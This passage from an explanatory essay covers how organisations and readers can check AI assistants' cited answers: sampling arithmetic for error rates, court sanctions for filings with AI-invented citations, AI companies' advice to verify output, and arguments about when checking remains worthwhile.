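An organisation whose assistant gives thousands of answers a day can't have people check them all, but it can check a random sample. Suppose reviewers check 60 answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, a clean sample of 60 would still turn up with a probability of

0.95^60 = 0.046

or about one time in 22. By the usual 95% standard, the sample therefore rules out rates much above 5% but not rates below it. A handy approximation is that a clean sample of n answers allows an error rate of up to about 3/n. It takes 300 clean answers to bring the limit down to 1%, and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. Three errors in 60 would mean a measured rate of 5% and an upper limit of about 12%.

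The same arithmetic applies to checking tools. Webb reports that Oumi's judge model, HallOumi, made no false positive judgements on a hand-checked sample of 25 accurate overviews. If each overview counts as one case, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 11%. Human reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of errors and find none in a sample of 60, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

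These limits hold only for the kind of answers in the sample. If one answer in 20 concerns medication, a random sample of 60 will contain about three, far too few to judge. The organisation should sample risky subjects separately and more heavily, and repeat the check after any change to the model, the search system or the documents. It should also use real users' questions, since the developers' own test questions may be easier.

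Checking that references exist doesn't require sampling, because software can check every one before anything is published or filed. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a service that compares citations with more than 18 million on record. People can then spend their time checking whether the sources support the claims.

Someone also has to be responsible for the checking. Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (June 2026) reported AI hallucinations throughout a report on AI by the accounting firm KPMG. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* describes an English insolvency case in which a junior solicitor used an AI tool that their firm was piloting, and the firm sent the court two letters containing false information. The High Court publicly admonished the firm, a partner and a senior associate.

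### How courts treat unchecked citations

Courts hold lawyers responsible for what they file, whichever tool they used. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, a New York federal judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions involving this kind of invented material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

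Charlotin's count includes warnings, people who represented themselves, and a few decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, so it isn't a count of punished lawyers. Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October and found that 587 involved lawyers and 885 involved people representing themselves. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases, about one in five, recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 with a payment of more than a dollar, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. The database can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contained unnoticed invented cases or how many lawyers used AI without trouble.

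Judges differ widely in how severely they respond to false citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* covers a New York federal judge who imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

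On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal judge asked for copies of the four cases, the lawyer submitted 1,395 pages of other case law. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. The judge also found that she had misrepresented seven other cases, which simply checking that the cases existed wouldn't have caught. She had also neglected several clients, so the invented cases alone don't explain the suspension.

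Lawyers who admit their mistakes quickly tend to fare better. In two 2026 decisions that Vaquill quotes, federal appeals courts wrote that the lawyers would or might have received lighter penalties if they had been more candid. A New York lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, which is about the accuracy of AI Overviews in Oumi's test. The court was not persuaded and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake citations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Lawyers must also check the output of specialist tools. In another case, the lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal publishers.

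Language models can invent material other than case law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

AI problems affected at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to a search of published judgments summarised in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). A senior crown prosecutor made the mistake most like one an ordinary reader might make. She cited a nonexistent case, which the Guardian understood came from an AI response to an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the Guardian account quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), by guestposter.

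Some courts now put the duty to check in writing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking for accuracy matters more as wholly invented authorities become rarer. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a special certificate for AI use but decided against it.

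### What AI companies tell users

The companies' advice is close to the first two checks on the list. OpenAI tells users to "check citations, open links, and verify details before relying on responses". Its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT can fabricate quotations, studies and citations. Anthropic tells people not to treat Claude as a "singular source of truth" and to review the sources it cites. Mistral AI's *Can I trust the models' output?* recommends checking whether responses are accurate, and Google tells people to double-check in small print under its AI Overviews.

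Anthropic goes further in its terms of service, telling users not to rely on any output "without independently confirming" its accuracy, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas. Few people could check every output and still save time. The warnings also appear with every answer, so they don't help a reader decide which answers to check.

### Objections to withholding full trust

Readers still have to decide how far to believe the cited answers they don't check, although some people argue that being able to check the sources makes trust unnecessary. Checking works well in court. The city of Cleveland challenged the four invented cases about two weeks after the lawyer filed her brief, because its own lawyers had the skill and a strong reason to look. Most answers have no opposing lawyer to check them, and few readers open the links. Checking may not settle whether an answer is right either,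 because the cited sources often don't fully support even correct answers.

A better objection is that checking will become pointless as models improve. Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Illingworth has also almost stopped seeing invented references.

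The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Yet the database had only about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). More than 200 older cases must have been found later, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way.

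Better models make many checks unnecessary. If 99% of answers were right and nothing else in the earlier calculation changed, checking would be worthwhile only when an error would lose the reader more than about 13 hours, instead of an hour and a half. Most everyday questions wouldn't need checking, but medical, legal and financial decisions often still would. The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Illingworth points out that people stop looking for mistakes when there are fewer of them.

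Human experts also make mistakes, so the last objection is that it is unfair to demand more of a machine. But some of those mistakes now come from AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of such references. Charlotin's database includes judges as well as lawyers. In one case it attributes invented citations to both a prosecutor and a judge, and Georgia's supreme court vacated the trial court's order.

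This is a good argument for judging people and machines by the same standard. If an assistant is right more often than the available expert on some kind of question, it deserves more confidence on that kind of question. OpenAI's Nick Turley sets a stricter standard than a reader needs for a single question. He says in Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source* that the company will keep advising people to double-check until ChatGPT is provably more reliable than a human expert "across all domains".

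People check experts when enough is at stake, so the fact that experts also make mistakes is no reason to skip checking a cited answer. A patient facing surgery may ask a second surgeon, whose mistakes will be at least partly independent of the first one's.
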